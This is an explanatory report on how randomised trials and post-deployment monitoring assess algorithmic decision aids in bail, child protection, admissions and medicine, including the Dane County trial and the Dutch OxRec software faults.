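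The signs help a hospital choose a remedy. If the tool helps at first and the benefit then fades, Wang and Baiocchi suggest regular retraining, or showing advice only when doctors are likely to find it useful. If it does harm at first and then helps, doctors can practise on realistic cases before using it on patients. A hospital can't tell from the numbers alone why behaviour changed, since a −4 could come from doctors who follow every alert or from doctors who ignore them all. Interviews can help to distinguish the two.

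Only 51 of the 274 trials in the review dealt with changing behaviour, although every trial included people who used the tool more than once. The count is approximate, because an AI tool did the search and screening and a single person checked the data it extracted.

### The stepped double wedge

Wang and Baiocchi designed a trial, called a stepped double wedge, to estimate all four effects. It randomly assigns decision-makers to schedules. Some always have the tool, some never have it, and the rest either gain it or lose it at staggered times. With five periods there are ten schedules, so the trial needs at least ten people, and preferably many more. In each period, the analysts compare people who have just gained or lost the tool with those who have had it all along or not at all. Wang and Baiocchi also give a formula for dividing people among the schedules to limit the worst possible error.

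A double wedge leaves few participants in each group, so it needs a large trial. In simulations where decision-makers came to agree with the tool more as they used it, the design needed about 175 participants to estimate the average global effect more accurately than a case-randomised trial if long use raised agreement by up to 20 percentage points. It needed nearly 3,700 if long use raised agreement by up to 5 points. The median trial in the review had 89. Wang and Baiocchi accept that a small trial may do better to give half its participants the tool throughout and the other half no tool, which estimates the global effect but not the other three effects.

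### What the comparison group sees

The comparison group should normally work the way the organisation does now, including with any older tool it already uses. The model can still run on those cases without showing staff its output, as Penda's tool did, so that testers can measure how often staff reach the same answer on their own.

This matters because the model has no effect in cases where the decision would have been the same without it. Suppose showing the recommendation raises agreement with it from 75% to 85% and correct decisions from 80% to 82%. If nobody rejects a recommendation because the model made it, the model changed 10 decisions in every 100. For a yes-or-no decision, a net gain of 2 correct decisions means that six of those changes corrected a mistake and four introduced one. A tester who saw only the rise in correct decisions would miss the four new mistakes.

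Twenty-one of the reviewed trials had no separate comparison group. Participants did each task without the tool and then repeated it with the tool, so some of their improvement may have come from taking a second look.

### Outcomes for people and agreement with the model

The main outcome should be something that happens to the people affected, such as deaths, missed hearings or wrongful investigations. Agreement with the model is easy to measure and can be measured immediately, but automation bias also raises it, so counting agreement as success may reward the behaviour that testers should worry about. Agreement is still worth recording because it helps to explain a result.

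The outcome must also include the harm that the decision itself can do. A tool that persuaded judges to detain everyone would nearly eliminate missed hearings, so a bail trial must also count days in jail. Randomisation avoids the selective labels problem because the testers can compare all missed hearings and all days in jail between the two groups.

### How many cases a trial needs

Suppose 10% of defendants miss a hearing, and a court wants to detect a fall to 8%. The earlier formula for comparing two error rates also works here, with the same 5% significance level and 80% power:

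*n* = 7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 0.02² ≈ 3,200 cases in each arm

This figure is enough if the court randomises cases within each judge's list. If it randomises judges, cases before the same judge tend to turn out alike, so each extra case adds less information. The intra-cluster correlation measures this likeness as the share of variation in outcomes that comes from differences between decision-makers. With *m* cases per decision-maker and a correlation of *r*, the testers multiply the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With 100 cases per judge and a correlation of 0.01, the multiplier is 1.99, so each arm (each group being compared) needs about 6,400 cases, or 64 judges.

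More cases per judge are a poor substitute for more judges. With 500 cases per judge, each arm would still need 39 judges and about 19,200 cases. Below about 32 judges per arm, no number of cases is enough. A court with 62 bail judges, like the one Angelova and colleagues studied, would have only 31 per arm and fall just short however long the trial ran. It could randomise cases instead of judges and accept some spillover, join with other courts, or settle for detecting only a larger effect.

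### Consent and fairness to those affected

A judge can agree to take part in a study, but the defendant faces the consequences and may never hear of it. Asking every defendant for consent respects their interest in the outcome. However, it can distort the results if people with long records refuse more often, and it is hard to arrange when a whole courthouse has switched to the tool. Ethics committees in many countries can waive individual consent if the study adds only minimal risk and would be impracticable without a waiver. A waiver is easier to justify for a tool that sends court reminders than for one that may lead to weeks in jail, although the defendant would have faced a bail decision even without the study.

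Random assignment also means that two people with the same record may be treated differently by chance. This is defensible while nobody knows whether the tool helps, particularly if the alternative is to use it on everyone untested. The people affected can still have a say in what the trial measures and when it ends. Fosset and colleagues include a patient or community representative on the team that oversees a model, and want such representatives to help set its fairness limits.

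### Stopping rules and harm to subgroups

Like a pilot, a trial needs stopping rules set in advance, because the case for random assignment weakens as results come in. *Democratising clinical trials research to strengthen primary health care* describes trials in which researchers analyse interim results frequently and drop a treatment once it crosses a preset threshold for futility, success or safety. Repeated checks make false alarms more likely, so the thresholds have to be stricter than for a single test. Under one common rule, a trial ends early for benefit only if a difference at least that large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 trials. Testers may reasonably demand less evidence to stop for harm. Decision-makers should not see interim results, because these could change how they respond to the tool.

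Harm to one group is harder to detect than a change in the overall rate. Suppose missed hearings fall from 10% to 8% overall, but rise from 10% to 12% in a group that makes up a fifth of defendants and fall to 7% among everyone else. A trial with 3,200 cases per arm would include 640 from that group in each arm, and would have only about a 20% chance of detecting the rise. Testers who expect a particular group to be at risk should therefore enrol more of its members. Checking every possible group makes false alarms more likely, since ten independent checks at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one.

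Fosset and colleagues would stop using the model for a subgroup as soon as a periodic analysis suggests harm, and continue with everyone else. Those patients return to standard care while engineers correct the model. In their example, a sepsis model becomes badly calibrated for patients aged 70 and over, so the hospital turns off alerts for them, recalibrates the model and runs it silently for seven days before restoring the alerts. This protects patients quickly, but if the evidence is weak, it could also take a useful tool away from a group whose poor results were due to chance.

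### Are trials too slow for models that change?

A conventional trial often takes several years from design to publication, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Fosset and colleagues therefore consider fixed trials a poor fit. They also argue that outside changes can ruin a trial, as when experts redefined sepsis in 2016. This second argument is weaker, because both arms would have gone through the change together. The comparison would have stayed fair, though its result would have mixed two definitions of the disease.

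Their main remedy is an adaptive platform trial, which runs under one master protocol and can add or drop arms as results arrive. Each new version of the model is added as a new arm, and old versions are dropped. The newest version still needs a comparison group from the same months, or a change in the patients could look like an improvement in the model. Habits are harder to deal with, because a doctor who stopped trusting version 1 may bring that distrust to version 2. Wang and Baiocchi define their four effects on the assumption that the model stays fixed throughout the trial, and they leave models and users that adapt to each other for later work.

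The other remedy is to decide in advance which updates need a new trial. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical AI file a "predetermined change control plan", which lists the changes they may make later. Fosset and colleagues propose a scale of responses for models already in use:

| What has happened | Response |
|---|---|
| Calibration drifts within preset limits, with no measurable effect on patients | Continue monitoring |
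| Performance falls in a way that may affect patients | Run a trial that measures both the corrected model's performance and patients' outcomes |
| The model fails badly, or the disease definition or standard treatment changes | Pause the model and run a full trial before using it again |

They would also let low-risk models with stable results at other sites skip the trial stage, while new or high-risk models would need a trial before deployment. However, a change that engineers consider small can have a large effect on users. Recalibrating a model may double the number of flags, and on Raji and Liu's account of tired judges, that alone could change how often people follow the model. A sensible rule would therefore also limit how much an update may change the number of flags.

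### Reporting standards

Three standards set out what researchers should report about medical trials of this kind. SPIRIT-AI (2020) covers the protocol, the plan researchers write before a trial starts. CONSORT-AI (2020) covers the report of the results. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers small, early studies in live use, such as pilots. Courts and welfare offices don't have to follow these standards, but most of the items would suit their trials too.

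*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, by Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, sets out CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to the general CONSORT checklist. Researchers must state which version of the model they used, what skills its users needed, how its output contributed to decisions, and what errors it made. The general SPIRIT and CONSORT checklists received new editions in 2025, but the original AI standards remain current. The EQUATOR Network, which keeps a register of standards for health research, lists no revision of the AI standards in *Reporting guidelines under development for clinical trials* or *Reporting guidelines under development for other study designs*.

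*Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI Incorporating Validation Strategies* (López Medina, 2026) reviewed 46 frameworks for evaluating medical AI and found that only 24.4% addressed human oversight.

Researchers also often leave out details that the standards call for. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, checked 74 reports of medical trials, nearly all involving large language models. Only 23% fully reported the model's version, and 34% fully described how people worked with the model when handling its inputs. The marking was strict, as a report got credit for an item only if it met every part of it. But "GPT-4" alone could mean any of several versions that perform differently, so a hospital reading a report that gives only that name cannot tell whether the trial tested the version it is about to buy.

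## What randomised trials have found

A few randomised trials have varied what staff saw while they made real decisions, then followed the people affected. Their results range from fewer injured children to no effect, and one alert may have done harm.

### The bail trial in Dane County

After an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judicial officer called a commissioner either releases the person on a signature bond (a promise to return to court) or requires cash bail. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the county tested the Public Safety Assessment in these hearings. Clerks calculated the scores and a recommendation for every case, but gave them to the commissioner only if the case number was even. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) explains that a court employee assigned the numbers in sequence and nobody else knew them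 in advance, so prosecutors could not steer a case into one group.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) compared each decision with the tool's recommendation and found that the tool had changed some decisions, although the overall share of signature bonds was almost the same with and without it. In the interim results, which cover 1,891 people, the commissioner chose a signature bond in 705 of 943 cases without the tool and in 705 of 948 cases with it.

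| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Tool recommended bail, commissioner chose a signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Tool recommended a signature bond, commissioner required bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Agreement rose from about 70% to 75.5%. Because of the tool, some people had to pay bail and others avoided it, and the two changes cancelled out in the total.

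*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results, which confirm a modest shift towards the recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity, 45% received a signature bond when the tool was available and 58% when it was not. Yet 28% of people in the tool group and 27% in the comparison group went on to commit a new offence. The tool had no significant effect on violent offences, missed hearings, days in jail or racial fairness. Prosecutors and defence lawyers also saw the printout, so the trial measured the tool's effect on the whole hearing.

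In the interim data, the tool had also appeared to make decisions more lenient for women and stricter for higher-risk men, but this evidence is weak because only 400 of the 1,891 people were women.

A test of the tool on past cases could have measured how well its scores ranked defendants. It would not have shown that the commissioner often departed from the advice or that the tool had no effect on crime.

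### The commissioner, the tool, or both

Ben-Michael and colleagues examined whether the commissioner made fewer mistakes with the tool. They counted a decision as a false negative if the person was released on a signature bond and then offended, and as a false positive if the person had to pay bail but would not have offended if released without it. Nobody can observe false positives directly, a difficulty known as the selective labels problem.

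Random assignment solves this for the comparison between the two groups, because both should contain about the same share of people who would not offend if released. If the commissioner releases more of these people in one group, false positives in that group must be lower by the same amount. Imai and colleagues' interim counts for new criminal activity show how this works.

| | Without the tool | With the tool | Change in errors |
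|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new offence | 22.4% | 21.3% | False negatives fall by 1.1 points |
| Signature bond, no new offence | 52.4% | 53.1% | False positives fall by 0.7 points |

Errors therefore fell by about 1.7 percentage points in total, but the margin of error for these raw counts is about 7 points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who used slightly updated data and took defendants' records into account, found no significant change in errors for any of the three outcomes.

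The researchers also asked what would have happened if the tool had decided alone, although no group in the trial worked that way. The comparison depends only on cases where the tool and the commissioner disagreed, because the two make the same mistakes when they agree. Where the outcome was unknown, they calculated the best and worst results the tool could have had. The tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases and the commissioner imposed it in 25%, so following the tool would have led to more unnecessary bail.

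Whether that makes the tool worse depends on how one weighs the errors. For missed hearings, the commissioner did better if an unnecessary bail order is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed hearing. For violent offences, the commissioner did better even if an unnecessary bail order is only 0.35 times as bad as an offence. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried weights from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the tool was clearly better. They also gave the same facts to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and it too was harsher than the commissioner. Llama 3 is far weaker than current models, so this is poor evidence about what a newer one would do.

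This is compatible with Angelova and colleagues' finding that 90% of bail judges did worse than the tool, because their comparison held the release rate equal and so tested only how well the judges and the tool ranked defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as Dane County had set them, including how strict they were. A tool can rank people better than a judge does and still recommend bail too often. A county in that position could keep the scores and make its grid of recommendations more lenient.

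### Two trials in child protection

The results in child protection are more encouraging. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomised whether staff at a US child welfare agency had an algorithm's support when deciding which reports to investigate. In the trial (N = 4,681), access to the tool reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 29% compared with staff working alone. It also reduced the agency's surveillance of Black children.

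According to Grimon and Mills, staff achieved this by looking more carefully at other information the tool had drawn to their attention, not by simply following the score. In an early analysis of the trial, staff with the tool were less likely than the comparison group to investigate families it rated as high-risk, and more likely to investigate those it rated as low-risk. Judged by how often staff agreed with it, the tool would have seemed a failure. A test of the model alone would also have missed the benefit, which came partly from how staff used information outside the score.

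The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. With two groups of equal size, the outcome would have to affect about 6% of children without the tool for a simple comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting a 29% fall. Hospital admissions for injury are probably rarer than that. Trials with too few cases to detect an effect reliably tend to overestimate the effects they do find, so the true reduction may be smaller.

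*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, reports a second trial that supports the general finding. The trial covered 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors who had the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and arranged more services for them, while decisions about lower-risk children changed little. Fewer reports of maltreatment followed, and the researchers found no evidence that racial gaps widened.

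Both trials found benefits, although supervisors in Northampton acted more forcefully on high scores and staff in the other trial may have followed them less closely. Later reports are an imperfect measure of harm, because a child in foster care is no longer at home, where relatives or neighbours might have reported a problem. Foster care can also be hard on children, so a full evaluation would track how they fared in the additional placements.

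### Two defensible scores for one applicant

Two models can be equally accurate overall and still give the same person different scores. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such differences affect decisions. The researchers worked with a selective US university during its 2022 admissions round, when it admitted 5.4% of 19,545 applications.

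The researchers trained one model on a single year of past applications and another on two years. The models had similar accuracy, with AUCs of 0.87 and 0.88 on one set of past applications. Each model scored applicants' chance of admission from 1 to 10. The two scores differed for 73% of applicants, and the average difference across all applicants was about 1.5 points. For each application, admissions officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random. This was more ethical than deliberately showing them scores from a model known to be worse for some applicants, because neither model was known to be inferior.

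Among the 14,305 applicants whose two scores differed, showing the higher one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The effect did not grow steadily with the gap between the scores. When the first model's score was three points higher, applicants were less likely to be admitted if that score was shown, but the opposite was true at some other gaps. This pattern looks more like chance than a consistent response to the score.

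Lee and colleagues conclude that the score officers saw largely did not affect their decisions, and that they can rule out an effect larger than about one percentage point. But only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so one point is about a quarter of an applicant's average chance of admission. Even the estimated effect of 0.42 points would raise that chance by about a tenth, from 3.96% to 4.38%. To detect a difference that small reliably, the trial would have needed about 36,000 applicants in each group, but it had about 7,150.

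The choice of model changed most applicants' scores, but officers' decisions mostly stayed the same. A test of the models alone would have shown only the change in scores, and so would probably have exaggerated the problem. The university told officers to treat the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, and no score admitted or rejected anyone automatically, so the result may not hold where a threshold triggers a decision. The trial had no group without scores, so it cannot show whether having a score helped.

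### Mammograms, kidney alerts and a clinic assistant

Health care has had the most trials, with 149 of the 274 in Wang and Baiocchi's review. Three of the largest had very different results.

The MASAI trial in Sweden compared two ways of reading mammograms from about 106,000 women. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read each scan, and a second read only those with the highest score. Radiologists using the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 in the comparison group, and did 44% fewer readings.

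Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which are found between two screenings and may have been missed at the first. In results published in January 2026, the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's aim of showing that the new method was not appreciably worse. The trial has not shown whether the new method reduces deaths. A test of the software alone could have counted the cancers it marked, but not those that a single radiologist might overlook after seeing a low score.

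*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of a pop-up that warned doctors when a patient's kidneys were suddenly failing. The trial included 6,030 patients in six US hospitals. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group and 20.9% in the comparison group had got worse, needed dialysis or died. In the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% in the comparison group. These two hospitals had only about an eighth of the trial's patients, and nobody has established why more patients died in the alert group.

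The kidney alert applied the standard medical definition to blood test results, so a test of its accuracy would have found almost nothing wrong. The trial showed that a correct warning can be useless, and perhaps dangerous, if it doesn't lead to better treatment.

Penda's trial of its language-model assistant in Kenya covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in 2025. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who saw the alerts. When Penda later contacted patients, 3.8% in the alert group and 4.3% in the comparison group said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant. A trial would need about 24,000 patients in each group to detect a difference that small, and more if patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. The trial is good evidence that the assistant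 reduced errors, but it does not show whether patients recovered better. Penda ran it with OpenAI, whose model the assistant used, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

### Three devices out of 1,357

Most medical AI on sale has had no trial of this kind. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) checked every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by 5 December 2025 and found registered trials for 34, or 2.5%. The main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure in 28 of these trials, and efficiency, such as workflow, in three. Only three had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life.

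US rules partly explain the gap. Most of the devices reached the market through a route that requires a maker to show "substantial equivalence" to an existing product, which may itself have little supporting evidence.

The count of three is probably too low. Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for trial registrations through links in the regulator's summaries, some of which they could not open, and did not search systematically for unregistered studies. They also classified trials by their main outcome, so a trial that recorded deaths as a secondary outcome would not count. Registration does not guarantee a strong design, since four of the 34 studies were retrospective and nine had fewer than 100 participants. Even if the true number were ten times higher, about 98% of the devices would still lack a trial focused on patient outcomes.

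Only nine of the 34 device trials reported any results by subgroup, and only three reported results by race or ethnicity.

### Why many effects are small

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. There are several possible reasons, and they call for different remedies. A tool can change an outcome only by changing decisions, so as a rough approximation:

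effect on the outcome = share of decisions changed × average effect of each changed decision

If staff ignore the advice, it changes almost no decisions. Even when it does change decisions, outcomes improve little if the advice is no better than staff's own judgement or if the decision has little influence on the outcome. When the outcome is also rare, even a worthwhile effect may be too small for the trial to detect.

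| Possible reason | What a trial needs to test it | Trials that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff ignored the advice | A record of the model's advice in both groups | Dane County, Penda |
| The model added little | Outcomes for each score, and the errors staff make alone | Dane County, in part |
| The decision barely affects the outcome | An estimate of how many people the decision influences | Dane County |
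| The outcome was rare | Enough cases to rule out a worthwhile effect | None of the trials with unclear results |
| The tool presented its advice badly | Two groups that see the same advice in different forms | None |

In Dane County, the commissioner's agreement with the tool rose by 5.6 points, so the commissioner did not ignore it. Danser and colleagues think the most likely reasons for the lack of effect are weak scores and the limited power of bail itself. People with high scores for missing court missed only slightly more hearings than people with low scores. However, this comparison included only people who spent some time out of jail, and the commissioner may have imposed stricter conditions on those with high scores, which would make the scores look less accurate than they were.

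Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of people would offend or miss court under one bail decision but not under another. Suppose the tool led to cash bail for an extra 13 people in every 100, as it did among those with a score of 5, and bail stopped 5% of them from offending. The rate of new offences would fall from 27% by only 0.65 percentage points. A trial would need about 73,000 cases in each group to detect this reliably, whereas the whole Dane County trial had fewer than 5,000. A more accurate tool would have the same problem. If the estimate is right, the county would gain more from looking for something that works better than bail, such as court reminders or transport to hearings.

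In the admissions trial, officers may have given the score little weight, or they may have relied on it but disregarded small differences. Lee and colleagues accept that their design cannot distinguish between these explanations. A third group of applications, presented without scores, would have helped. If decisions in that group had matched the rest, that would have suggested that officers were making little use of the scores.

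Poor presentation is the hardest explanation to test, because most trials compare one version of a tool with no tool. Penda's experience suggests that presentation matters. After managers began coaching clinicians and tracking how they used the assistant, the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved fell to about 20% in the alert group but stayed near 40% in the comparison group. However, coaching, practice and changes to the software happened together, so the trial cannot show which helped. Wang and Baiocchi's distinction between first use and long use would help separate the effect of practice from that of the other changes. A hospital could test presentation alone by giving two groups of doctors the same model at the same threshold, with a pop-up for one group and a line in the patient's file for the other.

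## Monitoring the model and its decisions after deployment

A trial measures one version of a model, used by particular staff over a limited period. After deployment, the cases, the software and people's habits all change, and there is usually no comparison group. Reviewers have to work from records of ordinary decisions and repeat their checks for as long as the model is in use.

### A reoffending score that was wrong for seven years

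Dutch probation officers advise prosecutors and judges about suspects and convicted people. In 2018 they began using OxRec, a tool developed at the University of Oxford that uses 13 facts about a person to rate their risk of reoffending within two years as low, medium or high. In 2025 the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) checked the probation service's software. Its report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, lists three programming faults that dated from the launch. The worst was that the software swapped the formulas for detained and non-detained people, so it rated many detained people too low and non-detained people too high. For people detained for less than six months, a second fault cancelled the first. The third was a wrong weight for drug problems, 0.512 instead of 0.571. The service had also set the tool to treat everyone as free of severe mental illness.

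The inspectorate ran the possible combinations of answers through the formula with and without these defects. For general reoffending, 14.4% of the results fell into a risk category that was too low and 6.7% into one that was too high. Some combinations are much more common than others among real clients, so the share of people affected may differ. Officers used the tool about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. If the simulated rates held for real clients, about 9,000 assessments a year would have shown the wrong category.

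An officer had little chance of noticing the swap, because a wrong score looked like any other and the software didn't show how much each fact counted towards it. The service could have found the swap by comparing scores with later offences, separately for detained and non-detained people, but it had validated the tool only before launch.

### What to record

Reviewers need a record of each decision made at the time, with at least seven items.

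| Record | What reviewers can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Inputs as the model received them | Whether the model worked from the right facts |
| Score | Whether predicted risks match what happened |
| Model version and threshold | Which cases a faulty version affected |
| Whether and when the person saw the score | Whether it could have influenced the decision |
| Decision | How often people follow the model |
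| Reason for any override | What the person knew that the model did not |
| Outcome | Which predictions were right |

Reviewers can't reliably reconstruct a model's inputs later from the main database. *DEPLOYR*, a paper about running models inside a hospital's record system, describes a silent trial in which 12 models performed worse than they had on past data. One possible reason was that information stored in the hospital's data warehouse was not available when the models made live predictions. Likewise, a reviewer who looked only at Allegheny County's original family records would have missed the false zeros that reached the model.

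Recording what the person thought before seeing the score also helps. The Dutch software showed officers the OxRec result and then immediately prompted them for their final judgement. Officers agreed with the tool in 78% of cases, but the inspectorate could not tell how often they would have reached the same conclusion alone. If officers had entered a provisional judgement first, reviewers could have counted how many changed it after seeing the score.

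Asking for a reason only when someone overrides the model makes agreement the easier choice. Dutch officers had to justify departing from OxRec, and some told the inspectorate that the tool meant they had less to think through and explain. An agency can reduce this incentive to agree by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where the person accepted the model's output.

### Recurring checks

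According to Okunola's *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, regulators encourage monitoring but do not specify how to detect drift. Each organisation therefore has to choose its own checks, and the most informative ones need outcome data that may take a long time to arrive. OxRec's predictions cover two years, so a fault could affect tens of thousands of assessments before reviewers had complete outcomes.

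Reviewers can look for signs of a problem before outcomes are known. *Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools* describes a US medical centre's model that predicts whether cancer patients will need emergency care within 30 days. The team tracked what it called leading indicators, which can reveal a problem before the 30 days have passed. Common examples are the share of missing values, the average of each input and the number of flags.

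One common measure of drift in an input is the population stability index. Reviewers divide the input into categories and compare each category's earlier share *e* with its current share *a*:

index = sum of (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a* / *e*)

If the share of patients without a blood count rises from 10% to 20%, the population stability index is 0.1 × ln 2 + (−0.1) × ln(0.8 / 0.9), or about 0.08. A common rule of thumb treats anything below 0.1 as stable, even though the share has doubled. Reviewers should therefore set tighter limits for inputs that the model relies on heavily.

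Drift in inputs or scores doesn't always make a model less accurate. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* reports a test in Scotland of a model frozen in 2014. By 2017 its scores had risen as the population aged, but it ranked patients as well as before. In another study, described by El Arab and colleagues, a model still ranked patients fairly well but its calibration got worse. Tracking only AUC would have missed this, so reviewers also need to compare predicted risks with actual outcomes.

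They should repeat these comparisons for each subgroup. If the error rate doubles from 10% to 20% in a group that makes up a tenth of cases, the overall rate rises only from 10% to 11%. Subgroups can also be defined by equipment. El Arab and colleagues cite a radiology study that linked false positives to the scanner's manufacturer.

Override rates for each decision-maker can show who may be following the model blindly or ignoring it. But if staff agree with the model 78% of the time on average, someone with 50 cases could have an agreement rate anywhere between 66% and 90% by chance. People who handle unusual cases will also have good reasons to override more often. An extreme rate is therefore weak evidence about a person's skill, but it is a reason to read their files.

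### Auditing cases where everyone agreed

Organisations that review only overrides and complaints, as many will be tempted to do, leave out cases where the model and the person made the same mistake. Suppose an agency uses the model from the earlier example, where the base rate was 7%, to score 1,000 cases and help decide which to investigate, and staff follow most of the model's flags.

| Model and person | Cases | Wrong decisions |
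|---|---|---|
| Flagged, investigated | 180 | 128 |
| Flagged, not investigated | 62 | 4 |
| Not flagged, not investigated | 728 | 10 |
| Not flagged, investigated | 30 | 26 |

A reviewer who read all 92 overrides would find 30 wrong decisions. In the other 138 wrong decisions, 82% of the total, the person agreed with the model. Reviewers should therefore draw a random sample from each of the four rows and scale up the results. The sample of unflagged cases has to be fairly large, because a reviewer who read 50 of the 728 files would have about an even chance of finding none of the ten missed cases.

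As in a silent trial, the people who judge the sampled cases should not see the model's score. They should not see the original decision either. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the scans that software has reported as normal without a radiologist. A welfare agency may prefer to check the paperwork first, to avoid fully investigating people nobody suspects.

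### How a useful model can look wrong

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* calls a model a "victim of its own success" when treatment prompted by its predictions makes it seem to overpredict. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, each with a 30% risk of a serious complication. Doctors treat them all, and the treatment halves the risk. As a result, 15 patients have the complication instead of the predicted 30, so the model seems to overpredict twofold.

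Outcomes alone can't distinguish this model from a bad one.

| True risk without treatment | Effect of treatment | Complications per 100 | How a predicted risk of 30% looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Halves the risk | 15 | Twice too high |
| 15% | None | 15 | Twice too high |
| 60% | Halves the risk | 30 | Exactly right |

The prediction was correct in the first row and twice as high as it should have been in the second. The prediction in the third row was far too low, but it would still pass an ordinary calibration check.

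Retraining the model on these outcomes can make matters worse. In the first row, a retrained model would predict a 15% risk for such patients. If the hospital's threshold is 20%, the model would stop flagging them, doctors might stop treating them, and the complication rate would return to 30 in every 100. A prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicts. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) points out that a hospital may be more likely to readmit an emergency patient whom a model had rated at high risk of readmission. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) cites a finding that a model's false positive rate rises when people rely on it too heavily and it is later trained on the results.

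One remedy is to record who received treatment and check the predictions against patients who did not. If doctors left 20 of the 100 flagged patients untreated and six had the complication, that would support the 30% estimate. But doctors may have left those 20 untreated because they looked healthier. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) shows that the method can still work if the records include the reasons for treatment, or if any remaining bias stays constant over time. As doctors come to trust the model and treat nearly everyone it flags, few untreated patients remain for comparison, and a decline in the model's performance can take longer to detect.

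### Withholding the score from a small group

A more reliable remedy is to withhold the score at random for a few patients. Suppose a hospital flags 1,300 patients a year and hides the score for 5% of them, or 65. The model's 30% estimate is sound if about 20 of the 65 have the complication, but too high if only about ten do. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, 65 patients are just enough to distinguish these two rates. Doctors will still treat some of these patients on their own judgement, so the group's complication rate reflects the risk under care without the model.

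The ethical objection is that some of these patients may be harmed to keep a measurement accurate. If treatment halves the risk and nobody in the group gets it, about ten of the 65 will have a complication that acting on the score could have prevented. A hospital that adopted the model because a trial showed a benefit cannot use the usual defence of a first trial, that nobody yet knows whether the model helps.

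Withholding scores is easier to justify when their benefit is uncertain, as in Dane County, where showing the bail tool's scores made no significant difference to people's outcomes. Where the benefit is well established, a hospital could withhold only scores just above the threshold, for a limited time, and always show the highest ones. This reduces the harm but leaves the accuracy of the highest scores unchecked. The hospital could also learn from computer failures that hide the score, provided they affect patients more or less at random.

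Even a well-calibrated score doesn't show how many complications the model prevents. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models* (Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu, 2020) found that standard accuracy measures show this only under strong assumptions, so estimating the benefit requires a separate causal analysis.

### Setting an alarm

Reviewers need a rule for deciding when a change is large enough to act on. Feng and colleagues describe the control chart, which plots a running statistic against a limit and raises an alarm when the statistic crosses it. One version, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, adds up small deviations that would look like chance in any single week.

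Suppose a model flags 100 cases a week and 40 of the flags are normally wrong. Each week the reviewer takes the number of wrong flags, subtracts 43 (the normal 40 plus an allowance of 3) and adds the result to a running total that never falls below zero. The alarm goes off when the total passes 24. If wrong flags rise to 48 a week, the total grows by about 5 a week and passes 24 in about five weeks. If the reviewer instead judged each week separately, with an alarm at 55 wrong flags, it would take about ten weeks on average to detect the same increase.

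The choice of statistic also affects how soon an alarm is raised and what it means. Feng and colleagues compare three options. A limit on the average share of correct predictions is easy to understand but can miss a problem in one group. Separate limits for named groups are more sensitive, but need more data and a correction for testing many groups at once. The strictest option checks for any group, named or not, for whom the model's predicted risks are too extreme. It may detect a problem sooner, but the group may be tiny or the fault may have existed since launch.

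A hospital or agency can set two alarm levels, one that triggers an investigation and a higher one that also suspends the model until the investigation is finished. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* recommends writing these levels, the responsible people and the criteria for withdrawal into a plan before deployment. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* lists review, recalibration, retraining, restriction and withdrawal as possible responses, depending on the risk.

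### Who can suspend the model

The inspectorate told the boards of the three Dutch probation organisations about the OxRec faults in July 2025. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn but did not pause the tool until 12 February 2026. At the usual rate, officers would have used it about 25,000 times in the seven months between the warning and the pause.

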